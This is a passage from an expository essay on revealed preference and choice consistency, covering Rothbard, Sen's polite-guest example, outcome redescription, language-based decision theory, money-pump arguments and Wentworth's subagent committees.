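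Since an ordering of this kind exists for any act on a finite menu, the theorem that agents pursue their highest-ranked end rules out no behaviour. The economist Alan Sweezy made a similar complaint, that "each individual acts as he desires" came down to "each individual acts as he acts". Rothbard replied that purpose distinguishes an action from the movement of a stone, so we can know that some desire lies behind an action and then use the action to find out which. That is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't let us use the theory to predict what someone will do next.

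### Does revealed preference assume constant tastes?

Rothbard's main objection to Samuelson's method was that it assumes a person's preference ranking stays the same over time. He thought its defenders believed they were assuming only that people are consistent. Following Mises, he distinguished consistency, which means having a transitive ranking at a given moment, from constancy, which means keeping the same ranking from one moment to the next. Inconsistency might be irrational, but he saw nothing irrational in a change of tastes.

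He was right about the logic. The shopper who bought more of the more expensive drink on both Monday and Tuesday violated GARP only if we assume her tastes didn't change overnight. Any test that combines purchases from different days tests both whether the shopper's preferences form an ordering and whether they stayed constant, and a failure doesn't show which condition failed.

Komendarczyk and colleagues avoid the assumption by assigning a date to each preference ordering. They can still number the ends on one day's menu by rank, but no single utility function covers every day. As a result, Monday's purchase provides no evidence about Tuesday's preferences.

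It can also be hard to tell whether an agent's preferences have changed. In the Crusoe model, Crusoe ranks capital above subsistence on day 2 and below it on day 3, when he already has his net and boat. But a Crusoe who always ranked deep catch first, then capital, shore catch and subsistence would have done the same things, since deep-water fishing wasn't available until day 3. To rule out a constant ranking, we would need to see a reversal, such as Crusoe fishing from the shore one day and building a boat the next when both were available on both days.

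Some reversals in a person's ranking of options may also come from a stable rule. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or who wants an orange only after a week of apples.

Rothbard may need to assume some constancy himself. He wanted demonstrated preference to support conclusions about welfare, for instance that an act of aggression leaves its victim worse off. Coelho (2025) argues in *Demonstrated preference* that this requires an extra assumption, that owners demonstrate a preference for keeping their property at every moment, even when they are far away and not thinking about it. He imagines a "death ray" that destroys property between one moment and the next. Beforehand, nobody has done anything to the property. Afterwards, the owner no longer has it and can't demonstrate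 a preference for keeping it. If we consider each moment only on its own, the ray therefore seems harmless. Counting the owner's earlier preference against the later loss would avoid this absurd result, but Coelho worries that it would bring the constancy assumption back.

### What the agent would have done

Economists more often define preference through dispositions. Schwarz's *Objects of revealed preference* describes the usual account, which supposes that we know what an agent would choose if asked to pick from a range of goods. C(M) is already dispositional in this sense, since it represents what the agent would choose from M.

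On an evening when all three docks are free, the warehouse robot with a list and the cyclic robot both drive to x, so each demonstrates a preference for x over y and for x over z. If crates had blocked y that evening, the robot with a list would still have gone to x, but the cyclic robot would have gone to z. Their dispositions therefore differ even though they behave identically that evening. Because each robot has all its dispositions at once, the definition covers every menu without assuming that anything stays constant over time.

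But an observer sees only the drive to x. If they can read the program, it may show what the robot would have done if y had been blocked. Otherwise they can block y the next evening and watch, but this shows what the robot is disposed to do the next evening. Treating it as evidence about the first evening assumes that nobody has changed the program in between. So constancy is no longer part of the definition, but the observer still needs to assume it to interpret the evidence. This assumption is easier to defend because one can judge it case by case. A robot's owner can check for software updates, and a person's taste in drinks is more likely to last an hour than ten years.

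Rothbard would have rejected this approach. The economist Vivian Walsh had distinguished "he is a smoker" from "he is smoking now" and wanted economics to use statements of the first kind. Rothbard thought these belonged to history and psychology, and he accused economists of "psychologizing" when they treated preference scales as existing apart from action. But his own definition also depends on something that didn't happen, because the concertgoer demonstrates a preference for the concert over the film only if he could have gone to the film. Komendarczyk and colleagues leave the modeller to specify which actions are available. The dispositional account requires many more facts of this kind, covering what the agent would have done as well as what it could have done.

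Rothbard objected to asking people what they would choose, because they value things differently when they are only talking about them, and they may lie. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines someone who insists that he loves classical music but has played Taylor Swift for 847 hours in the past year. Even an honest answer can be wrong. Someone who wants an apple today may expect to want one tomorrow, but then want an orange.

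### Other information and other expectations

If claims about preference concern what an agent would do, they should also cover what the agent would do with different knowledge or expectations. Schwarz describes a person who takes a cup of petrol, thinking it is water. The choice doesn't show a preference for petrol, because the person would have taken the other cup if they had known which one held the water. Similarly, a driver who keeps to the right in France may not like the right-hand side any better, since she would keep to the left if she expected everyone else to.

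Working out what someone would do if they had different information requires a model of their beliefs as well as their desires. In another of Schwarz's cases, a person chooses between a banana and what looks like an apple but may be made of wax. He points out that the choice depends on how confident they are that the apple is real and how bad a wax one would be, so it isn't enough to ask whether they believe it is real.

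Suppose the person values a real apple at 10, a banana at 6 and a wax apple at 0, and thinks there is a probability p that the apple is wax. Taking the apple is worth 10(1 − p) on average, so they take it if p is below 0.4 and take the banana if p is above 0.4. Someone with these values who thinks p is 0.5 will take the banana. So will someone who is certain that the apple is real but values real apples at only 5. Only the second person prefers bananas to real apples. If someone assured them both that the apple was real, only the first would switch to the apple.

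The numbers in this calculation represent more than a ranking. Schwarz notes that once agents can be uncertain, economists have to consider how those agents would choose between gambles as well as between goods. The observer also has to describe the act in a way that leaves open whether the apple is real or wax. "Taking an apple" already rules out wax, so Schwarz suggests something like "taking the thing that looks like an apple". He doubts that a suitable description always exists, because a person might give some small probability to their arms having just become paralysed, in which case they couldn't take anything.

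Another worry is that a preference defined as a disposition to choose can't explain any choice. If preferring tea means being disposed to take it, "she took the tea because she prefers it" may seem empty. Vredenburgh, in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, argues that such dispositions can be causes, and that they sometimes explain a choice better than facts about the agent's psychology do, for example when different psychological mechanisms could produce the same disposition. One customer might take tea out of habit, another for its taste and a third to avoid the caffeine in coffee. A café deciding how much tea to order needs to know only that all three are disposed to take it. Vredenburgh makes this second claim conditional on accepting that a general property can explain more than the particular mechanism behind it. The mechanism may still matter a great deal for predicting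 choices from new menus. If the café starts selling decaffeinated coffee, only the third customer has a new reason to switch.

### Can behaviour show a tie?

Rothbard held that action can never demonstrate indifference, because every act is a choice and every choice shows a definite preference. He considered the fable of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and starves. He pointed out that the ass has a third option, starving, which is the worst. A sensible ass would pick a bale by chance, for instance by tossing a coin. Rothbard maintained that even this wouldn't reveal indifference, because the toss would have given the ass a preference.

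Komendarczyk and colleagues follow him in their formal system, where comparability and asymmetry together rule out a tie between two different ends. But when two actions share an end, as with Crusoe's net and boat, choosing one doesn't reveal a preference between them. García (2023), in *A Brief Note on Indifference*, also argues that only preferences among ends matter for understanding action and that indifference between ends can't exist.

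A single act can't show a tie. Wysocki (2024) also accepts this, while otherwise criticising the account of preference and indifference given by Walter Block, one of Komendarczyk's co-authors. But that doesn't mean there are no ties. Taking the left one of two identical cans is compatible both with preferring it and with being equally willing to take the other.

According to Komendarczyk and colleagues, the philosopher Robert Nozick objected that economists who reject indifference still draw supply curves, which treat units of a good as interchangeable. Block allowed in reply that someone may be indifferent between two identical cans of cola before choosing, but not after taking one. On a dispositional account, only the situation before the choice matters. If the person is about to toss a coin and would take the left can on heads and the right can on tails, both cans are in C(M). The toss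 determines which can they take but doesn't remove the other from the set.

Repeated choices can provide evidence of indifference. The economists Charles Kennedy and Walsh proposed that a man is indifferent between A and B if he chooses each half the time when asked repeatedly. Rothbard dismissed this test because it assumes that preferences stay constant. He had a point, since someone who alternates between apples and oranges out of boredom chooses each half the time but may have a definite preference every day.

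If the observer has good reason to think that the agent's dispositions haven't changed, one choice of each option from the same menu is enough to show that those dispositions can produce either choice, even if the agent strongly favors one. But a short record can easily miss the less common choice. Suppose a customer takes tea nine times in ten and coffee otherwise, and her choices are independent from one visit to the next. Over five visits, she will take tea every time with a probability of about 59%, and an observer could wrongly conclude that she never chooses coffee.

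Even if we saw her choose each drink, we couldn't tell a tie from a preferential gap. The small-improvement test might distinguish them, but it requires learning what she would choose from a different menu.

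## A guest who chooses by the menu: how outcomes are described

Learning what someone would choose from a second menu helps only if we can tell which of its options were also on the first. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, described a case where this is hard to tell. A dinner guest politely takes nothing when the fruit basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two, because one will be left for somebody else.

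Let n be taking nothing, and let a and b be the two apples. Her choices are:

C({n, a}) = {n} and C({n, a, b}) = {a}.

These choices violate alpha. The guest chooses a from {n, a, b}, so alpha requires her to choose it from the smaller menu {n, a} too, but she chooses only n there. On the every-menu reading, she has no ranking between the apple and nothing.

The problem gets worse if we ignore which apple is which. If the only outcomes are "apple" and "nothing", both baskets offer the menu {apple, nothing}, but she chooses differently each time. C({apple, nothing}) then has no definite value, as with the robot whose two routes led to the same dock.

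Now suppose the outcomes are "nothing", "the last apple" and "one of several apples". The first basket offers {nothing, the last apple}, and she takes nothing. The second offers {nothing, one of several}, and she takes one of several. Neither menu contains the other, so the only smaller menus for alpha to apply to have a single option, and she has to invoke that. Alpha therefore holds, and an ordering fits both choices:

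one of several ≻ nothing ≻ the last apple.

The new description rules out some menus, because no basket can offer both the last apple and one of several. She therefore never chooses between those two outcomes, and we can rank them only by assuming that her preferences are transitive.

### What makes choices inconsistent

Sen concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is confused, because we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In another essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, he argued that it is.

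Alpha is still precise, since a table of choices either satisfies it or doesn't once the options are described. Sen argues that a violation need not be a fault. The guest's two choices conflict if all she wants is an apple, but not if she also wants to leave one for the others. Conversely, a guest who wants above all to be polite but takes an apple from both baskets satisfies alpha and fails to be polite.

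The cyclic robot also violates alpha, and it can be defended in the same way. Its program has a bug if the owner wants it to use the best dock available, but works as intended if the owner wants the next dock clockwise to take over whenever one is out of use. The robot's table of choices is the same in both cases.

### When no outcome appears twice

If describing outcomes more finely can make the guest's choices consistent, it can do the same for anyone's. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Let x₁ be "x when the alternative is y" and x₂ be "x when the alternative is z". Jack's preferences are now x₁ ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x₂, which do not form a cycle because x₁ and x₂ are different outcomes.

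The same method works for any table of choices. If each outcome is described as "x, chosen from menu M", no outcome appears on more than one menu. Each outcome can then be numbered 1 if the agent chooses it and 0 if it doesn't. On every menu, the agent chooses exactly the outcomes with the highest number, so a complete and transitive ranking fits whatever the agent does. Alpha, gamma, WARP and the other conditions no longer rule anything out, because they all compare choices from overlapping menus and no menus overlap any more. The ranking also can't predict choices from a new menu, because every outcome on that menu is new.

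The guest's redescription isn't empty in this way, because "one of several apples" can appear on other menus. If she refused an apple from a basket of three, she would be making a different choice from the same menu, {nothing, one of several}, and the ordering would no longer fit her choices.

| Description of the outcomes | Does the guest satisfy alpha? | What she could do next that wouldn't fit |
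|---|---|---|
| Which item she takes | No | Her choices already don't fit |
| Whether the apple is the last one | Yes | Refuse an apple from a basket of three |
| The item and the whole menu | Yes | Nothing |

Schwarz treats the problem as one of discovering what people value. Suppose you take an apple when you could have had a banana. You may like apples better, but perhaps you wanted to leave the banana for Schwarz, or to take whatever was on the left. You might even care about taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris when offered an apple or a banana. To avoid prejudging what you care about, we have to include all such details in the description of each option. But then the same option never turns up in two different situations, so we can't compare your choices. If we leave the details out, we may attribute the wrong preference to you. Schwarz writes that he knows of no good solution.

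### Limits on redescription

In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović criticises describing outcomes more finely to protect requirements such as transitivity from counterexamples. Anyone who allows some redescription needs a rule for when to stop, and theorists have proposed several.

Economists often assume that people care only about bundles of commodities. This assumption stops the regress, because a packet of tea is the same commodity in every shop. But people care about other things too, and Schwarz objects that the resulting utility functions often misrepresent their values. For example, the polite guest's preferences about apples would seem inconsistent, although she is consistently following good manners.

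The economist Kenneth Arrow required a description to include "everything that matters to the agent". *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates why. Its author has no preference between coffee and beer as such, but has one at 7 a.m. with cereal and another on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. Arrow's standard is right if we already know what matters to the agent, but it helps little if we are trying to learn that from the agent's choices, because we would need the answer before we could set up the menus.

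The philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as distinct when some difference between them could rationally justify preferring one, and as the same outcome otherwise. It is rational to care whether you are depriving somebody else of an apple, so taking the last apple and taking one of several are different outcomes. If Jack has no good reason to care what else was on offer, then x₁ and x₂ are the same outcome and his preferences still form a cycle.

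Broome's rule is better than a ban on mentioning the rest of the menu when describing an outcome. Bossert and Suzumura report another example of Sen's, in which a government outlaws every newspaper but its own. A reader who would have chosen the government's paper when all the papers were available may protest by refusing to read it. The reader has a good reason to distinguish "the government's paper" from "the government's paper when it has banned the others".

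However, applying the rule requires a theory of which preferences are rational, and that theory can't be derived from an agent's choices. The rule can also hide what an unusual agent cares about. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who is indifferent to anything that will happen on a future Tuesday. This person would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday, but would choose the mild pain if the days were swapped. If the day of the week is no reason to prefer one pain to another, both menus are {agony, mild pain} under Broome's rule. The person then seems to have no stable preference, even though an observer could easily have learned the simple pattern in their choices.

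In *Choosing and Describing*, Neumann (2007) considers a person who always picks the next-to-largest slice of cake. This person takes the small slice when the only other slice is medium, but takes the medium slice when a large one is also available. Neumann argues that the inconsistencies Sen describes disappear once the descriptions of the options include every feature relevant to the decision. These features must be non-normative, so a description can include "the largest slice on the plate" but not "the greedy choice". This keeps the theorist's moral opinions out of the data. But we have to know the agent's rule to tell that a slice's relative size is relevant, which concedes much of what Sen was arguing for.

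**A separate list of norms.** *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) leaves the outcomes as they are and represents a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option the agent may not choose from it. The guest's list has one entry, which forbids choosing a from {n, a}. Her choices are rationalisable given the norm if there is a ranking such that, from each menu, she chooses exactly the allowed options that rank at least as high as every other allowed option.

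With the apple forbidden, n is the only option on the smaller menu, so choosing it doesn't show how she ranks n against a. Her choice from the larger menu shows that she ranks a above n. On this account, she prefers the apple even when good manners stop her from taking it. On the redescribed account, she would rather go without than take the last apple. Both accounts predict the same choices from any basket of apples, so those choices can't show which is right.

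Bossert and Suzumura prove that Richter's method still works if we know the norm. We delete the forbidden options from each menu and check whether an ordering fits the agent's choices from what is left. But they don't restrict where norms come from, and an observer who can invent norms can explain any behaviour by forbidding everything the agent didn't choose on each menu and ranking all options equally. They don't recommend arbitrary norms, but their test is informative only if we learn the norm from something other than the choices we are testing.

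One can't safely infer the norm from the agent's own tastes either. In an earlier model by Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner, a polite person takes their second favourite option whenever they have a single favourite. Bossert and Suzumura object that, with a basket of one apple and one orange, a guest who prefers apples would have to take the orange even if everyone else at the table was hoping for it.

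None of these rules lets us draw the line from behaviour alone, but that matters more for some purposes than others. Schwarz points out that "decision theory" names different projects. Take a person who would regret turning down a better prize. If the aim is to capture what they care about, the regret belongs in the outcome. A modeller could instead define utility over money or goods alone and change the rule for combining utilities with probabilities. Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin call it "utterly unpractical" to model regret by redescribing outcomes, and Schwarz allows that they may be right for some applications. But a utility function defined over money or goods alone does not represent everything this person values.

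### What the agent expected

Sometimes a menu changes an agent's beliefs. In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the person accepts. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the person stays at home. This violates alpha, because the person chooses "stay at home" from the larger menu but not from {tea, stay at home}.

Bossert and Suzumura explain the choices by distinguishing what is on the menu from what the person cares about. The person ranks tea in a house without cocaine first, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine last. Suppose these are worth 10, 6, 2 and 0, and that the person normally sees a 5% chance of cocaine in the house. Accepting tea is then worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6 on average, which beats staying at home. Once the acquaintance has offered cocaine, tea is worth only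 2, which is less than staying at home. The offer changes the person's expectations without changing how much they value each outcome.

An action therefore reveals how the agent ranked the outcomes it expected, which may be quite different from what happened. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. She is alive, so he could have eloped with her. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* uses this to argue against defining preference by choice, since Romeo didn't prefer death to eloping. He ranked death above living without Juliet, which he thought was the alternative.

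Economists need the ordinary notion of preference, even if they also use "preference" as a technical term for whatever relation fits an agent's choices. In the technical sense, Romeo did prefer death to eloping. The ordinary notion is needed for cases like the 2016 presidential election, when shares in private prisons jumped after Donald Trump won because Hillary Clinton had proposed shutting the prisons down. The natural explanation is that investors wanted high returns all along and had changed their minds about where to find them. A theory that mentions only choices can't distinguish a change in what investors wanted from a change in what they believed.

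With only two actions, the same choice can fit opposite rankings. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* imagines giving King Charles a blue button that keeps the United States in NATO and a red button that makes it leave. Suppose he thinks there is a probability q that the buttons are wired this way, and otherwise that they are the wrong way round. Let s be the value he puts on the United States staying and l the value he puts on its leaving. Then:

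- Pressing blue is worth qs + (1 − q)l.
- Pressing red is worth (1 − q)s + ql.
- Blue is better than red by (2q − 1)(s − l).

If he thinks the wiring is probably correct (q = 0.9) and wants the country to stay (s = 1, l = 0), blue is worth 0.9 and red 0.1. The values are the same if he thinks the wiring is probably wrong (q = 0.1) and wants the country to leave (s = 0, l = 1), so he presses blue in both cases. In general, pressing blue shows only that 2q − 1 and s − l don't have opposite signs. If he thinks the two wirings are equally likely, his choice shows nothing about what he wants.

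Offering him the same buttons again wouldn't help, but we could let him choose between a bet that pays a prize if the wiring is correct and one that pays the same prize if it is wrong. His choice would show which he thinks is more likely, and combined with the button he pressed, it would show what he wants. But this assumes that he wants the prize and that winning it matters equally to him whether the country stays or leaves. So we can infer his beliefs from his choices only if we already know something about his values.

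Schwarz discusses a proposal by the philosopher Johanna Thoma that options should be described in a way consistent with the agent's beliefs about the available actions and their consequences, but he doubts that this is enough to avoid the problem. The person who took petrol by mistake knew that one cup held water and the other petrol, so "taking the water" and "taking the petrol" seem consistent with their beliefs. These descriptions still lead to the wrong conclusion, because the person didn't know which cup was which.

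Savage's functions from states of nature to outcomes can represent this kind of mistake, but then we have to know which functions the agent can actually choose. Schwarz considers one that yields an apple if the fruit in front of you is a real apple, and a banana if it is wax. The function is well defined, but you can't choose it without knowing whether the apple is wax. This is another reason to use descriptions like "taking the thing that looks like an apple", which pick out the same act in every state.

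### Constructing outcomes from described actions

The philosopher Adam Bjorndahl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern start from such descriptions in *Language-based Decisions*. In Savage's theory, the modeller supplies the states and outcomes, though the agent may not think in those terms. In theirs, the modeller supplies only a finite list of basic sentences and constructs the states and outcomes from the agent's preferences.

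Suppose the basic sentences are "the minimum wage is $15" and "the economy is healthy". The agent can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". For a sentence φ, the action do(φ) makes φ true, without specifying what else changes. The agent can also form conditional actions, such as "if the economy is healthy, raise the wage to $15, and otherwise do nothing". A situation specifies whether each basic sentence is true, so two basic sentences give four situations.

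The agent has a complete preference relation ≽ over all these actions. If it satisfies four axioms, the agent acts as if it maximised expected utility:

α ≽ β exactly when Σ π(ω) u(α(ω)) ≥ Σ π(ω) u(β(ω)).

Here π(ω) is the probability of state ω, α(ω) is the state to which action α leads from ω, and u is a utility function. Because do(φ) is vague, the theorem also constructs a selection function, which picks the particular state to which the action leads. The axioms are:

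- Cancellation: Take two equally long lists of actions that, in every situation, prescribe the same basic actions the same number of times. If each action on the first list except the last is at least as good as its counterpart on the second, then the last action on the second list is at least as good as the last on the first.
- Centering: Making φ true only in situations where it is already true is as good as doing nothing.
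- Specific conditions: If φ could come true in several ways, then in any given situation do(φ) is as good as making it true in one particular way.
- Transitive closeness: In a given situation, X counts as at least as close as Y if the agent is indifferent between do(X or Y) and do(X). This relation is transitive.

Most of the derivation relies on cancellation. For example, cancellation implies that preferences are transitive. Suppose α ≽ β and β ≽ γ. The lists (α, β, γ) and (β, γ, α) contain the same actions, so they prescribe the same things in every situation. The first two comparisons hold, so cancellation gives α ≽ γ. Cancellation also implies independence, which means that if two plans differ only when the economy is healthy, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what both prescribe when it isn't.

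The third axiom is more restrictive than it looks. It requires a vague action, such as "take an apple or a pear", to be exactly as good as one of the definite ones. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears and treats the vague action as a coin toss between them. They rank it below taking an apple and above taking a pear, which is reasonable but violates the axiom.

In the construction, each state records how things are now and how they were before the action. "Holding an apple, taken when it was the last" and "holding an apple, taken when there were several" are therefore different outcomes, provided the language has a sentence about how many apples there are. The polite guest can then satisfy the axioms without special treatment. The triviality problem is also less severe, because the list of sentences limits how finely outcomes can differ. Two sentences allow four situations, and so only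 16 combinations of before and after. But the theorem doesn't determine which sentences the modeller should include, and an observer who leaves out the number of apples will still misunderstand the guest.

The theorem also doesn't separate belief from value. The proof allows π to be any distribution that gives every situation a positive probability, and adjusts the utilities to compensate. Suppose a policy-maker's preferences show that raising the wage contributes 2 to the expected total through situations where the economy is healthy, and −3 through those where it's weak, with doing nothing as zero. If both kinds of situation have probability 0.5, the utilities are 4 and −6. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the utilities are 2.5 and −15. The products are 2 and −3 in both cases, so every preference between actions is the same. A policy-maker with the first set of numbers thinks a weak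 economy is as likely as a healthy one, while a policy-maker with the second thinks a weak economy is unlikely but considers raising the wage in one much worse. We couldn't distinguish the two even with a complete record of their preferences over described actions.

Such a record would not stay valid for long either. Schwarz warns that preferences between descriptions like "taking the thing on the left" vary with the context even when the person's values don't. Someone who learns that the apple on the left is wax will immediately rank that action differently.

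*Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the theory to plans with several steps, such as ringing a doorbell and then ringing again if nobody answers. Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that any complete and transitive preference over such plans has an expected-utility representation if it satisfies a suitable form of cancellation. Cancellation also requires the agent to be indifferent between logically equivalent descriptions, so someone who would agree to "not both tea and coffee" but refuse "no tea or no coffee" violates it. The theory still allows some effects of wording. A voter may react differently to requiring that every citizen earn at least $15 an hour and requiring that every business pay it, as long as the language treats these as separate basic sentences. Bjorndahl and Halpern admit that cancellation isn't particularly intuitive, and they hope to break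 it into weaker axioms that are easier to judge.

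## An agent that trades from where it stands: cycles, money pumps and gaps

The warehouse robot chose its dock from the same starting point every evening, because someone carried it back there each morning. Most agents instead start each choice where the last one left them. If someone has swapped a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, having the anchovy pizza may affect which swap they accept next.

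### Reading a ranking from moves

Suppose an agent is in state s and gets one final offer to move to state t. Its menu is {s, t}, because it can stay in s. We write s → t if it would move. The offer has to be final, because an agent that expects further offers may accept a state it dislikes in order to reach a better one.

To conclude from s → t that the agent ranks t above s, we also need to know what it would do if it started in t and could move to s.

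| In s, offered t | In t, offered s | What the choices fit |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Stays | t ranks above s |
| Stays | Moves | s ranks above t |
| Might do either | Might do either | A tie or a preferential gap |
| Stays | Stays | The agent favours whichever state it is in |
| Moves | Moves | The agent favours whichever state it isn't in |

In the first three rows, the agent invokes the same states from {s, t} wherever it starts, so C({s, t}) has one value. In the last two rows, the value depends on the starting state. Let Cₛ(M) be the set of states the agent invokes from menu M when it starts in s. If Cₛ(M) = Cᵣ(M) whenever the agent could face M from both s and r, the earlier definitions give the same ranking from every starting state, and we can treat the agent's moves as evidence of that ranking.

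Sometimes an agent's choice depends on both its current state and how it got there. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. He deals with this by splitting New York into two states, one for each route. The traveller's choices are then consistent from each state. But no journey leads directly from "New York, having come from Washington" to "New York, having come from Philadelphia", so the traveller's moves can't show a ranking between them.

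### A cycle that costs money

Suppose an agent holds x and has the cyclic robot's pairwise preferences: x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x. It starts with 10 units of money and will pay 1 for each move to something it ranks higher.

| Move | What the agent now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | x | 10 |
| x → z | z | 9 |
| z → y | y | 8 |
| y → x | x | 7 |

The agent is back at x and 3 poorer, and whoever is making the offers can start again. This is called a money pump.

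In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a dean who offers a new professor three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (x), an associate professorship at $5,500 (y) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (z). The professor prefers the more prestigious post when the salaries are close, but prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays so much more. The professor starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the professor has the original contract again and has lost $60.

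An agent might avoid this by never paying for anything. Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent can't do this, because anyone who prefers z to x must prefer it by some margin and so should be willing to give up at least a little for it.

The agent must also care about the money. The essay *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that if "x" describes everything the agent cares about, then an agent that returns to x has lost nothing. To describe a loss, we have to include the money in the states, so that "x with 10" and "x with 7" are different states and the agent prefers the first.

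### When an ordering exists and when its absence does harm

We can use conditions such as alpha and WARP to check whether some ordering fits an agent's choices, but they don't show that an agent without an ordering will end up worse off. The cyclic robot fails alpha whether or not anyone ever charges it for changing docks.

Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent whose preferences break some rule will, in some situation, do worse by its own standards than it could have done. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) to treating their conclusions as theorems. A theorem that derives a utility function from a list of axioms needs no assumptions about the world, but a money-pump argument for one of those axioms relies on substantive assumptions that might be false, for instance about how agents choose when they face several decisions in a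 row.

Thornley also notes that philosophers usually conclude from these arguments that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom, while people who work on AI safety often conclude that sufficiently advanced AI systems will satisfy it. Gustafsson defends only the claim about rationality. He assumes that preferences are irrational everywhere if they would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, so it doesn't matter how unlikely anyone is to meet the dean. He says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects. Predicting that real agents won't have cyclic preferences therefore requires two more assumptions: that agents meet such offers often enough to matter, and that something then changes their preferences.

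### Can the agent see it coming?

The agent in the table treats each offer as if it were the last. Now suppose it knows from the start which offers are coming, and the exploiter charges only for the final trade. Let x⁻ be x with 1 less unit of money. The agent is offered z in exchange for x, then y for z, then x⁻ for y. It ranks x⁻ above y and z above x⁻.

The agent can work backwards from the last offer, which it would accept because it prefers x⁻ to y. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with x⁻, and it prefers to keep z, so it will refuse. Accepting the first offer will then leave it with z, which it prefers to x. It therefore makes one free trade and stops, and the exploiter gets nothing.

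*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, presents a pump that still works because the exploiter persists after a refusal. In Gustafsson's version, the exploiter makes at most three offers and repeats any that the agent refuses. Once the agent has taken z, refusing y only means that it will be offered y again, take it and end with y. Accepting y the first time lets it go on to x⁻, which it prefers to y, so it accepts. Refusing z at the beginning would also leave it with y, because it would be offered z again and then y. The agent therefore accepts every offer and pays.

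This reasoning has a weak point. The agent has to predict what it would do after making a mistake, and it has to assume that it would be perfectly rational from then on. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out, that is implausible, since an agent that has just blundered has some reason to doubt itself. They offer a new pump to meet this worry. The version in *Money-Pump Arguments* asks for the money first:

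| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | It keeps x but pays 1, and the offers stop | It gets the second offer |
| Second | It swaps x for y, and the offers stop | It gets the third offer |
| Third | It swaps x for z | It keeps x |

The agent would accept the third offer, because it prefers z to x. At the second offer it is therefore choosing between y and z, and it would take y. At the first offer it is choosing between x⁻ and y, so it pays 1 to keep x. It could have kept x for nothing by refusing three times.

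Here the agent doesn't need to trust itself after a mistake. Suppose it reached the third offer without making one. It would then be thinking clearly and would take z. But it prefers y to z, so refusing y at the second offer would have been a mistake. It therefore can't reach the third offer without a mistake, and similar reasoning shows that it can't reach the second without one either.

Gustafsson shows that if the agent's preferences also stay the same when prices change slightly, the exploiter can lengthen the series until the agent pays more than $1,000,000 to keep what it already had.

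### Sticking to a plan

An agent that could make a plan and stick to it would refuse all three offers and keep x. This agent knows from the start that it would prefer z to x when the third offer arrives, so it can't rely on itself to refuse.

Gustafsson excludes this with a principle he calls decision-tree separability, under which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that such assumptions are very restrictive. Gustafsson answers that an option the agent has already turned down is a sunk cost, like money already spent on a bad investment, and shouldn't affect its next choice.

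Separability is a serious principle for judging whether an agent is rational. It is less useful for predicting behaviour, because people often keep to a plan even once they would rather abandon it. Thornley makes this point about artificial agents, since a designer could build one that sticks to a plan even if doing so were irrational in Gustafsson's sense.

An agent with cyclic preferences would also have to choose a plan, which is hard when no option in {x, y, z} is maximal. Gustafsson considers a rule that helps, under which the agent rejects an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. This rules out x⁻, because x beats both x⁻ and y, the only option x⁻ beats. The rule leaves x, y and z acceptable, so an agent that followed it and kept to its plan would never pay for x.

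### An agent that keeps the pizza it has

Wentworth's pizza agent does not trade in a cycle. It keeps whichever topping it already has, anchovy or mushroom, so it belongs in the fourth row of the table of moves. An indifferent agent would swap in either direction if paid a penny. This agent refuses, so nobody can use those swaps to pump money out of it.

Wentworth suggests thinking of such an agent as a committee that accepts a trade only if every member agrees. He calls the members subagents. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and his co-author David Lorell cast themselves as the committee and score five pizzas:

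| Member | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee accepts a trade from mushroom to pepperoni. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the reverse. They also disagree about pepperoni and anchovy. The committee therefore ranks pepperoni above mushroom but doesn't rank anchovy against either.

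Every trade the committee accepts raises both members' scores, so it can never return to a pizza it has given up. The same holds if the members also care about money, since neither would agree to a trade that left them worse off.

Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many states, once we add the rankings that transitivity implies. The method for completing a partial ranking, described earlier for shoppers, shows why. If the agent has no ranking between s and t, one completion puts s above t and another puts t above s. If we give each completion to one member, the members all agree on exactly the comparisons in the original ranking. The smallest number of members needed is called the ranking's order dimension, which is two for the pizzas.

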